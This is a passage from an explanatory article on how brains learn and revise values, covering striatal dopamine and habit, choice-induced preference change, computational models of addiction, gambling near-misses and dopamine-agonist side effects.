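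The recordings fitted this rule. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum declined as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how the mice moved. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice for the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, dopamine rose again during the same familiar movement. An unexpectedly large or small reward did not significantly change dopamine there.

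To test whether this dopamine signal drives learning, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made one of the two choices. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that choice. The light did not change the choice on the trial when it was delivered, and releasing dopamine when the outcome arrived had no effect. The mice also didn't seek out a place where they received the stimulation, so it was probably not pleasant. After a naturally larger burst of dopamine, a mouse was also more likely to repeat its choice, and it followed a path more similar to its previous one.

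A learner with only this rule can't learn the task, because it starts by turning left and right at random and learns to keep doing so. In the researchers' model, an actor and critic that learn from reward first discover which turn is rewarded. Once the mouse mostly makes that turn, the action error strengthens it further, and the combined learner improves faster than one that uses reward alone. If the actor's connections weaken once reward becomes predictable, the repetition system gradually takes over. Silencing neurons in the tail had little effect early in training but disrupted choices increasingly once mice were getting more than about 65 per cent right, which fits this account.

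Reward can correct such a tendency only indirectly. Suppose H is 0.9, α is 0.1, and left turns stop bringing water. The mouse hears the sound and turns left. The action error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so H rises to 0.91 even though the turn went unrewarded. If the mouse turns right on the next trial, the error is −0.91 and H falls to about 0.82. The missing water lowers the critic's estimate, but this weakens the tendency only if it leads the mouse to do something else.

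This consequence is a prediction of the model. Greenstreet and colleagues measured and changed dopamine but did not report what trained mice do when the water loses its value. They also studied the tail of the striatum, whereas Yin and colleagues damaged the upper outer part. Dopamine in the upper outer part also rises with movement, and Greenstreet and colleagues propose that it carries the same kind of error. However, they found responses to reward in a neighbouring area just in front of the tail. Dopamine in the tail responds to threats, such as a puff of air, as well as to movement, perhaps through a different group of neurons.

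### Objects that monkeys remember for months

The caudate nucleus is a part of the primate striatum with a head at the front and a tail at the back. Its tail corresponds to the tail of the striatum in mice. Okihide Hikosaka's laboratory at the US National Eye Institute has studied how monkeys use the two ends to learn which objects bring reward. In *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail*, Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2014) describe how neurons in the head learn and change an object's value quickly, while neurons in the tail learn slowly but retain what they have learned.

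Learned object values can last for months. *Ecological Origins of Object Salience* summarises experiments that Yasuda and colleagues published in 2012 with objects whose values had stayed consistently high or low. The team recorded from neurons in the caudate tail's circuit that lie in the substantia nigra, next to the dopamine neurons. These neurons still responded differently to good and bad objects after more than 100 days, and a monkey could learn the values of over 300 objects.

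The circuit affects where a monkey looks. The neurons in the substantia nigra normally inhibit the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that directs the eyes. When a formerly valuable object appears, the tail of the caudate inhibits these neurons, letting the eyes move towards the object. *Optogenetic manipulation of a value-coding pathway from the primate caudate tail* (Amita, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that activating this connection with light made such eye movements easier. According to *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate*, monkeys that could look wherever they liked looked longer at objects that had once brought reward, although looking no longer earned them anything. *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory* reports that inactivating the tail impaired this habitual looking.

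Values that change quickly depend on a separate circuit through the head of the caudate. Kim and Hikosaka concluded in 2013 that this circuit holds object values only briefly and contributes to deliberate choices. The head and tail receive dopamine from different neurons, and Griggs, Kim and colleagues found in *Flexible and Stable Value Coding Areas in Caudate Head and Tail* (2017) that they also receive different inputs from the cortex and from deeper regions. A monkey can therefore have two values for the same object. Suppose both circuits value an object at 1, and the object then stops bringing reward. If the head's learning rate is 0.5, its value falls to about 0.03 after five encounters. If the tail's is 0.01, its value is still about 0.95 and takes 69 encounters to halve.

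*Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations of the value* reports that the ventral striatum in people and monkeys also distinguishes formerly rewarded objects after several days, so long-lasting values are not confined to the tail.

It is also unclear whether the tail stores values. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that the dopamine neurons that supply it in monkeys don't respond to differences in reward, and are active before eye movements to the opposite side. The tail could have learned to repeat eye movements that another circuit first directed towards good objects. Its activity would then look like a memory of how much an object was worth, but would actually reflect how often the monkey had looked at it. This is a new interpretation of older data. If it is right, the slow-learning estimate in the example may be the wrong model.

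### What renewed contact corrects

An animal usually has to meet an outcome again to revise its value, as Dickinson's rats had to try a drink when they weren't thirsty. Whether this changes a habit depends on whether the animal meets the outcome through the habitual action. Yin's sham rats fell ill after drinking sugar and drank less of it the next time, but they didn't press the lever less. If the lever had delivered the spoiled sugar, each press would have lowered the cached value of pressing. Habitual rats also sometimes come back under the control of the outcome when pressing the lever produces no food for long enough.

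The 100-day result shows that time alone does little to weaken the monkeys' stable values, but not how much 100 days of seeing the same objects go unrewarded would weaken them. The tail of the caudate learns slowly, so correction would probably be slow too. Meanwhile, a monkey could choose correctly using the head of the caudate while its eyes still went to the wrong object.

A tendency strengthened by repetition is the hardest to change, because experiencing the outcome isn't enough. People can override an old response if they are told that the keys have changed and have time to prepare, but a mouse has to try the other side.

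## Preferences that change without any reward

A habit can outlast the reward that created it. People's preferences can also shift when they have received no reward at all, which would be value drift in the strict sense. Psychologists have produced such shifts mainly by having people press a button when they see certain pictures, or by having them choose between things they like equally. Both effects are probably real, but the effect of choosing is much smaller than it seemed for fifty years.

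### Pressing a button for snacks

In 2014, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin introduced a method called cue-approach training. Hungry volunteers first bid for 60 snacks in an auction, which showed how much they wanted each one. They then saw pictures of the snacks for one second each. With some snacks, a tone sounded about three-quarters of a second after the picture appeared, and the volunteers had to press a button before the picture vanished. The computer adjusted the timing so that they succeeded in about 75 per cent of attempts. They received no feedback on whether they had succeeded and no reward for pressing. Every snack appeared equally often, so those with the tone were no more familiar than the rest.

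Next, the volunteers chose between pairs of snacks for which they had bid similar amounts. One snack in each pair had always come with the tone. If the training had no effect, they should have picked that snack half the time. Across four experiments with 102 people, they picked it 63 per cent of the time when they had bid a lot for both snacks, and 55 per cent when they had bid little for both.

Neither pressing the button nor hearing the tone changed preferences on its own. Across two experiments, 68 volunteers pressed the button for every snack unless they heard the tone, and they did not come to prefer the snacks they had pressed for. Another 31 people heard the tone without pressing anything, and their choices did not change either.

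The researchers then repeated the auction. Bids for the favourite snacks fell, as extreme bids tend to do the second time, but by about 12 cents less for the snacks that had come with the tone. A group that skipped the choices before the second auction showed no significant difference, so choosing the snacks may have contributed to the smaller fall.

When twenty people from the group with the most training returned after about two months, they still picked the trained snacks 60 per cent of the time. *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change* (Itzkovitch, Oren and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for about a year after a single session. One group pressed when two asterisks appeared, and the other pressed when a number appeared showing how much money they might win.

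Right after training, both groups chose the trained snacks on roughly 55 per cent of trials. The preference was still there at every follow-up in the asterisk group, including the last one after 13 months, but in the money group it had disappeared by the first follow-up, about six weeks after training. We would expect the opposite if the reward had caused the preference. But only 15 of the 56 people in the asterisk group came to the last session, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant only at the first follow-up. People also made the same kinds of choices at every session, which could have helped preserve the preference, although it did not do so in the money group.

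### What the training changes

The Texas researchers think the training makes people pay more attention to the trained snacks. They tracked the eyes of 18 volunteers, and the volunteers looked longer at a trained snack than at an untrained one, even when they then rejected the trained one. Schonberg and Katz propose that preferences can change through a circuit of attention-related brain areas that works alongside the dopamine system.

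Itzkovitch and colleagues suggest instead that pressing the button in time is satisfying in itself, so the training provides an internal reward. *Mechanisms of Choice Behavior Shift Using Cue-approach Training* includes this among the explanations it tests. If this explanation is right, there was a reward signal even though the training gave no food or money. The person would be attributing the satisfaction of pressing the button to the crisps, which is misgeneralisation rather than drift. The behavioural results don't settle which explanation is correct.

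### Liking what you chose

The older line of research began with the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1956. Brehm asked people to rate household objects, choose between two they had rated similarly, and then rate everything again. They rated the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower.

Leon Festinger explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance. Choosing the toaster means giving up whatever was good about the lamp, which is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding that the lamp wasn't so good. Daryl Bem thought that people infer what they like from what they see themselves choose. In both accounts, the choice changes the preference. Psychologists found the same pattern many times, including in young children and capuchin monkeys.

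Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's method would produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two objects the same rating often already likes one more, and the choice reveals which.

Suppose someone's true liking for a toaster is always 8 and for a lamp always 6. Each time they rate an object, the rating is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. In the first round they happen to rate both objects 7, so the experimenter treats them as equal and offers a choice between them. The person takes the toaster.

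| | True liking | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster (chosen) | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Lamp (rejected) | 6 | 7 | 6 |

On average, the chosen object rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 1, a total "spread" of 2. If the person were careless and took the toaster only three times in four, the average spread would be 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. The average spread would be the same if the person chose after the second rating, too late for the choice to affect either rating.

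The same problem affects a 2007 experiment with four-year-olds. The children chose between two stickers that they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third. They picked the rejected one only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for children who had not made the first choice. But if a child prefers the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B), the third sticker (C) can fit into the child's ranking in three ways (A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B), and B ranks above C in only one of them. So we should expect children to pick B about a third of the time even if their preferences are fixed.

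Chen and Risen tested their argument by having some people choose after the second ranking. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. By the second ranking, these prints had moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who had already chosen and 1.75 places among those who had not yet chosen, a difference that was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among those who had already chosen and 0.94 places among those who had not, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Choosing may therefore have moved the prints apart by about one place in the second experiment, and about half of the apparent effect there was not caused by choosing.

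Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the bias must always appear. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although a version of it holds in a particular case. This weakens Chen and Risen's general claim, but not the evidence that the bias appeared in students who had not yet chosen.

### Choices that reveal nothing

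Keise Izuma and colleagues used the same control in a brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010). They found that choosing changed people's ratings and their striatal activity by more than the bias could explain.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided the problem by using a choice that could not reveal existing preferences. They told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway, but only strings of symbols appeared. The computer then showed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated equally, and marked one as the person's choice.

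People later rated the destinations they thought they had chosen slightly higher than before, by roughly a tenth of a point on a six-point scale, but their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two other groups, with 39 people in total, the computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change. This is good evidence that a choice can affect a preference without any reward or real information about the options. But the participants had been told that their choices could reflect hidden preferences, so they may have taken a random button press as evidence about what they liked.

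*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four results from experiments that controlled for the bias. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the traditional studies. In some experiments that control for the bias, only preference for the rejected item fell. In others, only preference for the chosen item rose, and some found no effect.

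It is much less certain how long the effect lasts. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between holiday destinations and contacted them again about three years later. People still rated the destinations they had picked in close choices higher than they had before choosing, but only nine people remained in each group. Izuma and Murayama also object that the control group made its choices three years late, when those choices may have been a poorer guide to the original preferences, and that the study did not report a significant difference between the groups at the long delay.

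### People who forget what they chose

In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported that people with amnesia showed the usual increase in preference for art prints they had chosen over those they had rejected, although they had trouble remembering which prints they had chosen. This seemed to show that choosing changes a stored value automatically, since people might need to remember a choice to revalue an option in order to justify it.

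But the experiment used the traditional method. Izuma and Murayama note that the students who chose after the second ranking also showed a spread, even though they had not yet made a choice to remember. The people with amnesia may have had stable preferences and given imprecise rankings.

Later work suggests the opposite. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, link the change in preference to memory for particular past events. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, conclude that the change depends on such memory. If so, choosing may not alter a stored value. Someone who rates Greece a second time may remember having picked it and rate it slightly higher for that reason. The preference would then fade as the person forgot the choice, which makes an effect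 that lasts three years harder to explain.

### The same value in different neurons

A learned value could also drift because the neurons that represent it change. In *representational drift*, the set of neurons that respond to something gradually changes, but this does not necessarily change the value.

Suppose one brain region computes the value of an odour by adding up signals from another region. At first, neurons A and B each contribute 0.5, so the value is 1. A month later, B and C respond to the odour instead. If C also contributes 0.5, the value is still 1, and the animal behaves as before. If C has a weaker connection and contributes only 0.2, the value falls to 0.7, even though the odour still predicts the same reward.

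Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in the prefrontal cortex of eight mice (*A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex during reward learning*). The mice learned that one odour always led to a reward, another led to it half the time, and a third never did. The researchers followed 371 neurons through a tiny lens in the brain over three days of training. Each neuron's activity resembled its activity the day before more than expected by chance. A model fitted to a neuron's activity on the third day also predicted its activity on the first two days better than chance. Five of the mice learned a second set of odours on other days, and the neurons responded similarly to both sets.

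In the mice, much the same neurons kept the same role for at least a few days. But Ottenheimer and colleagues cite reports of prefrontal activity changing over time, and of responses in the smell-processing cortex drifting over weeks when an animal rarely meets an odour. Some value signals seem to last much longer, since the monkeys' neurons still distinguished good objects from bad ones after 100 days.

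The mouse experiment can't show whether values would stay stable without reward, because the mice received rewards in every session. If a weaker connection had lowered an odour's value to 0.7, the next reward would have produced a positive error and started to raise it again. To test for drift, researchers would need to leave the mice alone for months, then measure the neurons and the first response to each odour before giving any new reward.

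### Whether consumption reverses the change

In most of these experiments, people liked the options about equally before training. Training that moves a choice from 50 to 63 per cent can decide between two such snacks, but this is not evidence that it could make someone choose a food they dislike. A person who picks crisps over chocolate they like about equally also loses little or no reward, so the reward signal would not correct the preference.

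When the change in preference is larger, consuming the chosen option should correct its value, but the rejected option should stay undervalued until the person tries it.

A 1971 study by Victor Vroom and Edward Deci, cited by Sharot and colleagues, gives some support to this asymmetry. Vroom and Deci found that people overvalued their chosen option less once they had experienced it, but continued to undervalue the option they had rejected. The support is weak because the study is old and did not control for the bias that Chen and Risen identified.

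Nobody seems to have tested directly whether eating the snacks reverses the effect of cue-approach training. Itzkovitch and colleagues used popular Israeli brands, so their participants probably ate some of them during the year, and the preference lasted anyway. This makes sense if the training changed what people notice rather than how good they expect the food to taste. The snacks would then taste as expected, so eating them would produce no prediction error.

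## Drugs and gambling that distort the error signal

A snack that tastes as expected produces no prediction error. An expected dose of cocaine may still produce one, because cocaine stops neurons from reabsorbing the dopamine they release, and dopamine builds up even when the user knows exactly what the drug will do. Amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine, nicotine stimulates the dopamine neurons, and heroin raises dopamine indirectly. If dopamine carries the error that trains value estimates, these drugs alter the training signal that a fixed reward signal was supposed to protect.

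### An error that never reaches zero

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish turned this idea into a model by adding one term to the temporal-difference error:

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

D is the dopamine the drug adds, and "max" means the error is the larger of the two quantities. The ordinary formula still applies to food.

Suppose food and the drug each bring a reward of 1, nothing follows either, and the learning rate is 0.5. The drug also adds a D of 0.2.

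| Trial | Error, food | Value of food after | Error, drug | Value of drug after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.75 |

The estimated value of food settles at 1, while the estimate for the drug passes 1 on the third trial and then rises by 0.1 with every dose.

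This growth depends on the second quantity in the formula. Redish assumes that the error cannot fall below D, however high the estimate. If the drug only added 0.2 to the ordinary error, the error would reach zero once the estimate was 1.2, and the drug would have the same effect as a slightly larger meal.

In Redish's simulations D, the drug's direct contribution to the error signal, was only 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.5, raising an already inflated value estimate by 1 would take 80 doses. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a brain rise forever, and showed that his main results still held if each dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective.

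The model explains why people with an addiction still respond to prices and alternatives, but less than we might expect. A simulated learner often gave up the drug for a large enough ordinary reward, but the more doses it had taken, the larger that reward had to be. The same increase in cost also reduced drug use less than it reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards. Redish suggests this is why vouchers for not taking a drug help some patients but not all, and predicts that they work best early in an addiction.

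Another prediction was that experienced users should have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas an expected meal produces only the burst at the cue. Recordings from rats taking cocaine showed both. But Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that later work found the two bursts in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which a model with a single error signal does not explain. According to *Disordered gambling*, tests in humans have given less clear results.

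### Cues that should not have been blocked

The most direct test of the model used blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. Under the model, cocaine always produces an error of at least D, so the rat should learn about the tone as well.

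In 2007 Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this in rats that gave themselves cocaine. The first cue blocked learning about the second, just as it does with food. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues took this to show that Redish's prediction was wrong in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (2009).

The result is stronger evidence against a large D than a small one. With Redish's D of 0.025 and a learning rate of 0.5, ten pairings would raise the value of the second cue by only 0.125, which would be easy to miss in an experiment. But a small D also makes the drug's distortion develop more slowly.

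Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, thought cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the clearing of dopamine but also makes dopamine neurons fire less, while nicotine increases the short bursts that are thought to carry the error. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine infusions. For ten days, some rats in each condition received the reward together with a first cue, while the others received the two separately. For the next four days, every group received a second cue with the reward. The rats could then press one lever that turned on the second cue and another that did nothing.

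Rats trained with food showed blocking. They pressed the active lever 59 per cent of the time if they had already learned about the first cue and 69 per cent if they had not. Rats trained with nicotine showed no sign of blocking, with corresponding figures of 57 and 55 per cent.

This supports Redish less than it seems to. Neither nicotine group pressed the active lever reliably more than half the time, so even the rats with nothing to block their learning had not clearly learned about the second cue. Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had worked hardest for the first nicotine cue. These rats pressed for the second cue 74 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for eight similar rats trained with food. Redish later described this as what the model predicted. But the difference is small for groups of this size, and the researchers had no comparable group of keen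 nicotine rats without earlier training.

In another experiment, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then had only one lever, which gave a smaller dose. Under Redish's 2004 model, every further dose should have made that lever more valuable, but the results did not fit this prediction. Redish now thinks the model may describe only the minority of animals that lose control of their drug use. That is plausible, since most rats and people who take drugs don't become addicted, but it makes the model hard to test unless researchers can identify that minority beforehand.

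Activating dopamine neurons directly avoids the other effects of drugs. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate these neurons in rats just as an already predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about a second cue, which the first cue would normally have blocked them from learning about. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* describes a later experiment with a similar design, which used one-second trains of light pulses to imitate a natural error. An artificial error can therefore undo blocking, but it is less clear that the cue gains a value of its own, since cues did not in the three earlier experiments with artificial activation.

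### A baseline that rises

Dezfouli and colleagues kept Redish's extra dopamine but proposed that the brain measures rewards against a baseline, and that long drug use raises it:

δ = max(r + V(next) − V(now) + D, D) − (R̄ + κ)

R̄ is the average reward the learner has been getting. The last term, κ, is the damage the drug has done to the baseline. (It is unrelated to the κ in the salt model.) It starts at 0, rises slowly with each dose towards a fixed maximum, and falls slowly when the learner gets ordinary rewards instead.

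Suppose D is 0.2 and R̄ is negligible. At first the error after a dose can't fall below 0.2. Once κ has also reached 0.2, the error can fall to zero, so the estimate stops growing and a cue that predicts the drug can block learning about another cue. If κ rises further, the estimate starts to fall. The same κ reduces the error after a meal, so the learner comes to undervalue food and other rewards. This fits evidence that people dependent on cocaine respond less to money, and that rats need stronger stimulation to activate their reward systems after long daily access to cocaine but not short access.

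The revised model fits more of the evidence. It also implies that a person who stops taking the drug misvalues ordinary rewards as well as the drug until κ has fallen, whereas in Redish's model that person values ordinary rewards correctly.

### What cocaine is worth to a rat

All these models rely on drugs coming to have a very high value, but the experimental evidence for this is mixed. One way to measure value is to keep raising the number of lever presses a rat must make for the next dose. By this measure, rats often value cocaine more than water sweetened with saccharin. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between the two, most chose the sweet water.

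Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision systems, probably habit in the first and planning in the second, and that these value cocaine differently. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports evidence for a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, so a rat that has just had some will press more vigorously no matter what it wants. When the researchers made 23 rats wait ten minutes after each reward, long enough for this effect to wear off, the rats worked much less for cocaine, about as hard as for sweet water. The delay did not affect how hard they worked for sweet water.

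A minority of rats choose cocaine over sweet water, and Redish says these are the same rats that will cross an electrified floor to get the drug. For the majority, cocaine may have no inflated value for the models to explain.

### Wanting a drug without liking it more

A different theory puts the distortion in the brain's reaction to cues. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of the salt experiment) and Berridge (2024) review an idea they first published in 1993. They propose that dopamine produces "wanting" but not the pleasure of consuming a reward. In vulnerable people, drugs make the dopamine system more sensitive, sometimes for years, so the person wants the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

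If repeated drug use raises the multiplier for bodily need in the salt formula from 1 to 3, a cue with a learned value of 1 attracts the person with a strength of 3, even though the learned value is still correct. In Redish's model, by contrast, the learned value becomes incorrect.

Experiments on rats support the idea that wanting and liking are separate. Drugs that alter dopamine change how hard a rat works for a sweet taste, but not the facial expressions that go with enjoying it. Drugs that act on opioid receptors do change those expressions.

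*Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a direct test of sensitisation. After repeated doses of cocaine and a period without it, rats pressed a lever more when they were given a cue that predicted food. The researchers chose conditions in which the cue would have little effect on normal rats, and it had no effect on rats that had received harmless injections. Because the reward was food, an inflated value for cocaine can't explain the extra pressing.

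Researchers disagree about how many drugs the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction covers. Some argue that heroin and other opioids can be addictive without the dopamine pathways the theory relies on. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that the theory does apply to opioids, but accept that this is controversial.

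### The dispute over drug habits

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins have argued since the early 2000s that drug use starts as a choice and becomes a habit as control moves from the lower to the upper part of the striatum. On this account, a long-term user may keep seeking a drug whose effects they no longer want. Cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol can all make animals less likely to reduce a behaviour when its outcome loses value.

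The best-known human evidence comes from a 2016 paper by Karen Ersche and colleagues, which Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* reprints with notes. Their experiment compared 72 people dependent on cocaine with 53 people with no history of drug or alcohol abuse. All learned to respond for points worth money and, in a separate task, to avoid electric shocks. When some of the points lost their value after long training, the cocaine users were more likely than the others to keep responding for them. Long training did not have this effect in the shock task.

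However, the participants were earning points, so the experiment shows that cocaine users form some habits more readily or control them less well, but it doesn't show that habit drives them to buy cocaine. It also can't show whether the drug caused this difference or whether people who already differed in this way were more likely to become dependent.

Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that most drug seeking is a deliberate choice by someone who expects the drug to help. People who are more dependent choose drugs over other rewards more often, and stress, low mood or withdrawal strengthens this preference. The habits seen in drug-exposed animals often disappear when the animal has several options or when its responses still earn a reward, and both conditions usually hold for people seeking drugs. Redish gives the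 example of someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which is unlikely to be a well-practised routine.

Researchers have since moved on to arguing about the word "compulsion". Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, accept that drug users have habits but doubt that these amount to compulsion, which animal researchers define as continuing despite harm. They argue that this definition misses much of what doctors see in patients. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that they exaggerate the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder by leaving out what the two have in common. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continue their criticism in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*.

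Hogarth's view seems safer for most drug seeking, because long training has rarely produced lasting habits in healthy people. Habit could still explain parts of it, such as lighting a cigarette without noticing. Someone acting from habit has to practise a different response, while someone who drinks to escape low mood needs another way to feel better.

### Near-misses on a slot machine

A slot machine can produce brain activity that normally goes with winning, without any drug. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, built a simple machine with two reels of six pictures. The player or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, then the right reel spun. If it stopped on the same picture, which happened on one play in six, the player won 50p. It stopped one position away, a near-miss, on two plays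 in six, and further away on the rest.

Forty people rated their feelings after each play. Near-misses felt less pleasant than other losses but made people keener to continue, provided they had chosen the picture themselves. This came mostly from plays in which the winning picture stopped just past the line.

Another 15 people played in a brain scanner. Near-misses produced more activity than other losses in the ventral striatum and the insula, a region of cortex that responds to signals from the body. Both areas responded to real wins too.

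The striatum responded to near-misses whoever had chosen the picture, but near-misses made people keener to play only when they had chosen it themselves. Across people, this keenness correlated with activity in and around the insula, not in the striatum. These findings don't quite fit the idea that the brain treats a near-miss as a small win. A prediction error doesn't explain the keenness either. The player may expect to win as the reel slows, which would produce a positive error, but the error should be negative when the reel stops, and that should put the player off.

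Clark and colleagues suggest that players mistake a game of chance for a game of skill. An archer whose arrow lands just outside the bull's-eye is probably improving, so it makes sense to value the near-miss and try again. On the slot machine, the chance of winning the next play was one in six regardless of the previous result. If Clark and colleagues are right, the near-miss effect is a misgeneralisation that the machine's designers can exploit. In earlier work, people kept gambling longest when about 30 per cent of plays were near-misses, compared with 15 or 45 per cent. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a review, cites two studies in which near-misses led players to report more wins than they otherwise would.

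In 2007, Redish and colleagues offered a reason why thousands of unpaid near-misses might not correct the mistake. In their model, a win raises the value of the present situation, but a loss can lead the learner to decide that it was in a different situation. A gambler who wins on Friday learns that the machine pays. After losing on Saturday, the gambler concludes that Saturday was an unlucky night, so the value learned on Friday doesn't fall. This fits the fact that gamblers often have an early big win and often explain away their losses.

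### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and some of the drugs that treat it, called dopamine agonists, activate dopamine receptors directly. A few patients who had never gambled much started to lose large sums after they began taking these drugs.

In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They found that 5.0 per cent had a gambling problem, 5.7 per cent bought things compulsively, 4.3 per cent had binge-eating disorder and 3.5 per cent had compulsive sexual behaviour. At least one of these problems affected 17.1 per cent of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of those not taking one.

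The survey assessed each patient only once, so it can't show what they were like before treatment. Doctors also tend to give agonists to younger patients, who were more likely to have these problems anyway, and some patients may have hidden their behaviour. But the difference is large, and it agrees with many reports of patients whose gambling began after they started an agonist and stopped when they came off it. Agonists are probably a cause, although more than four-fifths of the patients taking them had none of the four problems.

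One explanation is that agonists weaken learning from losses. The drugs mainly activate D2-type receptors, and if they keep doing so when dopamine dips after a disappointment, they may mask the dip. In a 2004 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues, Parkinson's patients were better at learning which options to choose, but worse at learning which to avoid, when they were on medication than when they were off it.

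A small change of this kind can make a bad bet look good. Suppose a bet wins 1 a fifth of the time and loses 0.5 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.2. A learner that weighs good and bad errors equally estimates the bet's value at about −0.2. If bad errors count only a quarter as much as good ones, the estimate settles around 0.25, where the rare large gains balance the frequent but underweighted losses. More betting doesn't correct the estimate, because the learner underweights each new loss in the same way.

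Incentive sensitisation offers a different explanation, that the drugs make patients want to gamble more without changing what they have learned about the casino. Robinson and Berridge discuss a related condition, dopamine dysregulation syndrome, as a form of addiction. Lowering the dose could help to separate the two explanations. If the urge disappears within days without further betting, the drug was probably amplifying wanting. A false estimate of 0.25 should remain until the patient bets again and this time learns properly from losing, or corrects it in some other way.

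### Corrupting the signal and exploiting it

Cocaine, nicotine and dopamine agonists corrupt the training signal because they change dopamine or its effects regardless of what the person has gained or lost. Saccharin has no calories, but it doesn't corrupt the signal, because it triggers the innate response to sweetness in the usual way and the brain correctly learns that sweet water tastes sweet. Heroin also triggers an innate response, by activating the opioid receptors through which the body's own chemicals produce pleasure, but it corrupts the signal too, by raising dopamine.

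A near-miss in gambling exploits a learned estimate of value. It gives the player neither money nor a primary reward such as a sweet taste, so it works only on someone who has learned that coming close is a good sign.

These differences affect what can correct the behaviour. The player's reward signal is accurate, so unpaid near-misses could correct the estimate if the player stopped explaining them away. A rat that drinks saccharin gets the sweetness it predicted, so there is no error to correct. It would need another signal, such as continuing hunger, to learn that the drink does not feed it. With a corrupted signal, further experience can make the estimate worse, as in Redish's table. The correction then has to come from outside the learning process, for example from a doctor who changes the prescription.

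### A drug that reduces craving

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, may reduce the wanting itself. It imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals. In a trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported a greater fall in craving and drank less when offered alcohol in the laboratory. At home they had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

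That pattern could mean the drug makes people stop sooner without weakening whatever makes them start. The trial did not measure dopamine or what the participants had learned about alcohol, so it can't show whether semaglutide lowered a value estimate, reduced the pull of cues or made alcohol less pleasant. Semaglutide also slows stomach emptying and can cause nausea, either of which could put people off a second drink. If it only suppresses wanting while it is in the body, the learned value of alcohol will remain after the injections stop.

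## Learned goals that act as rewards

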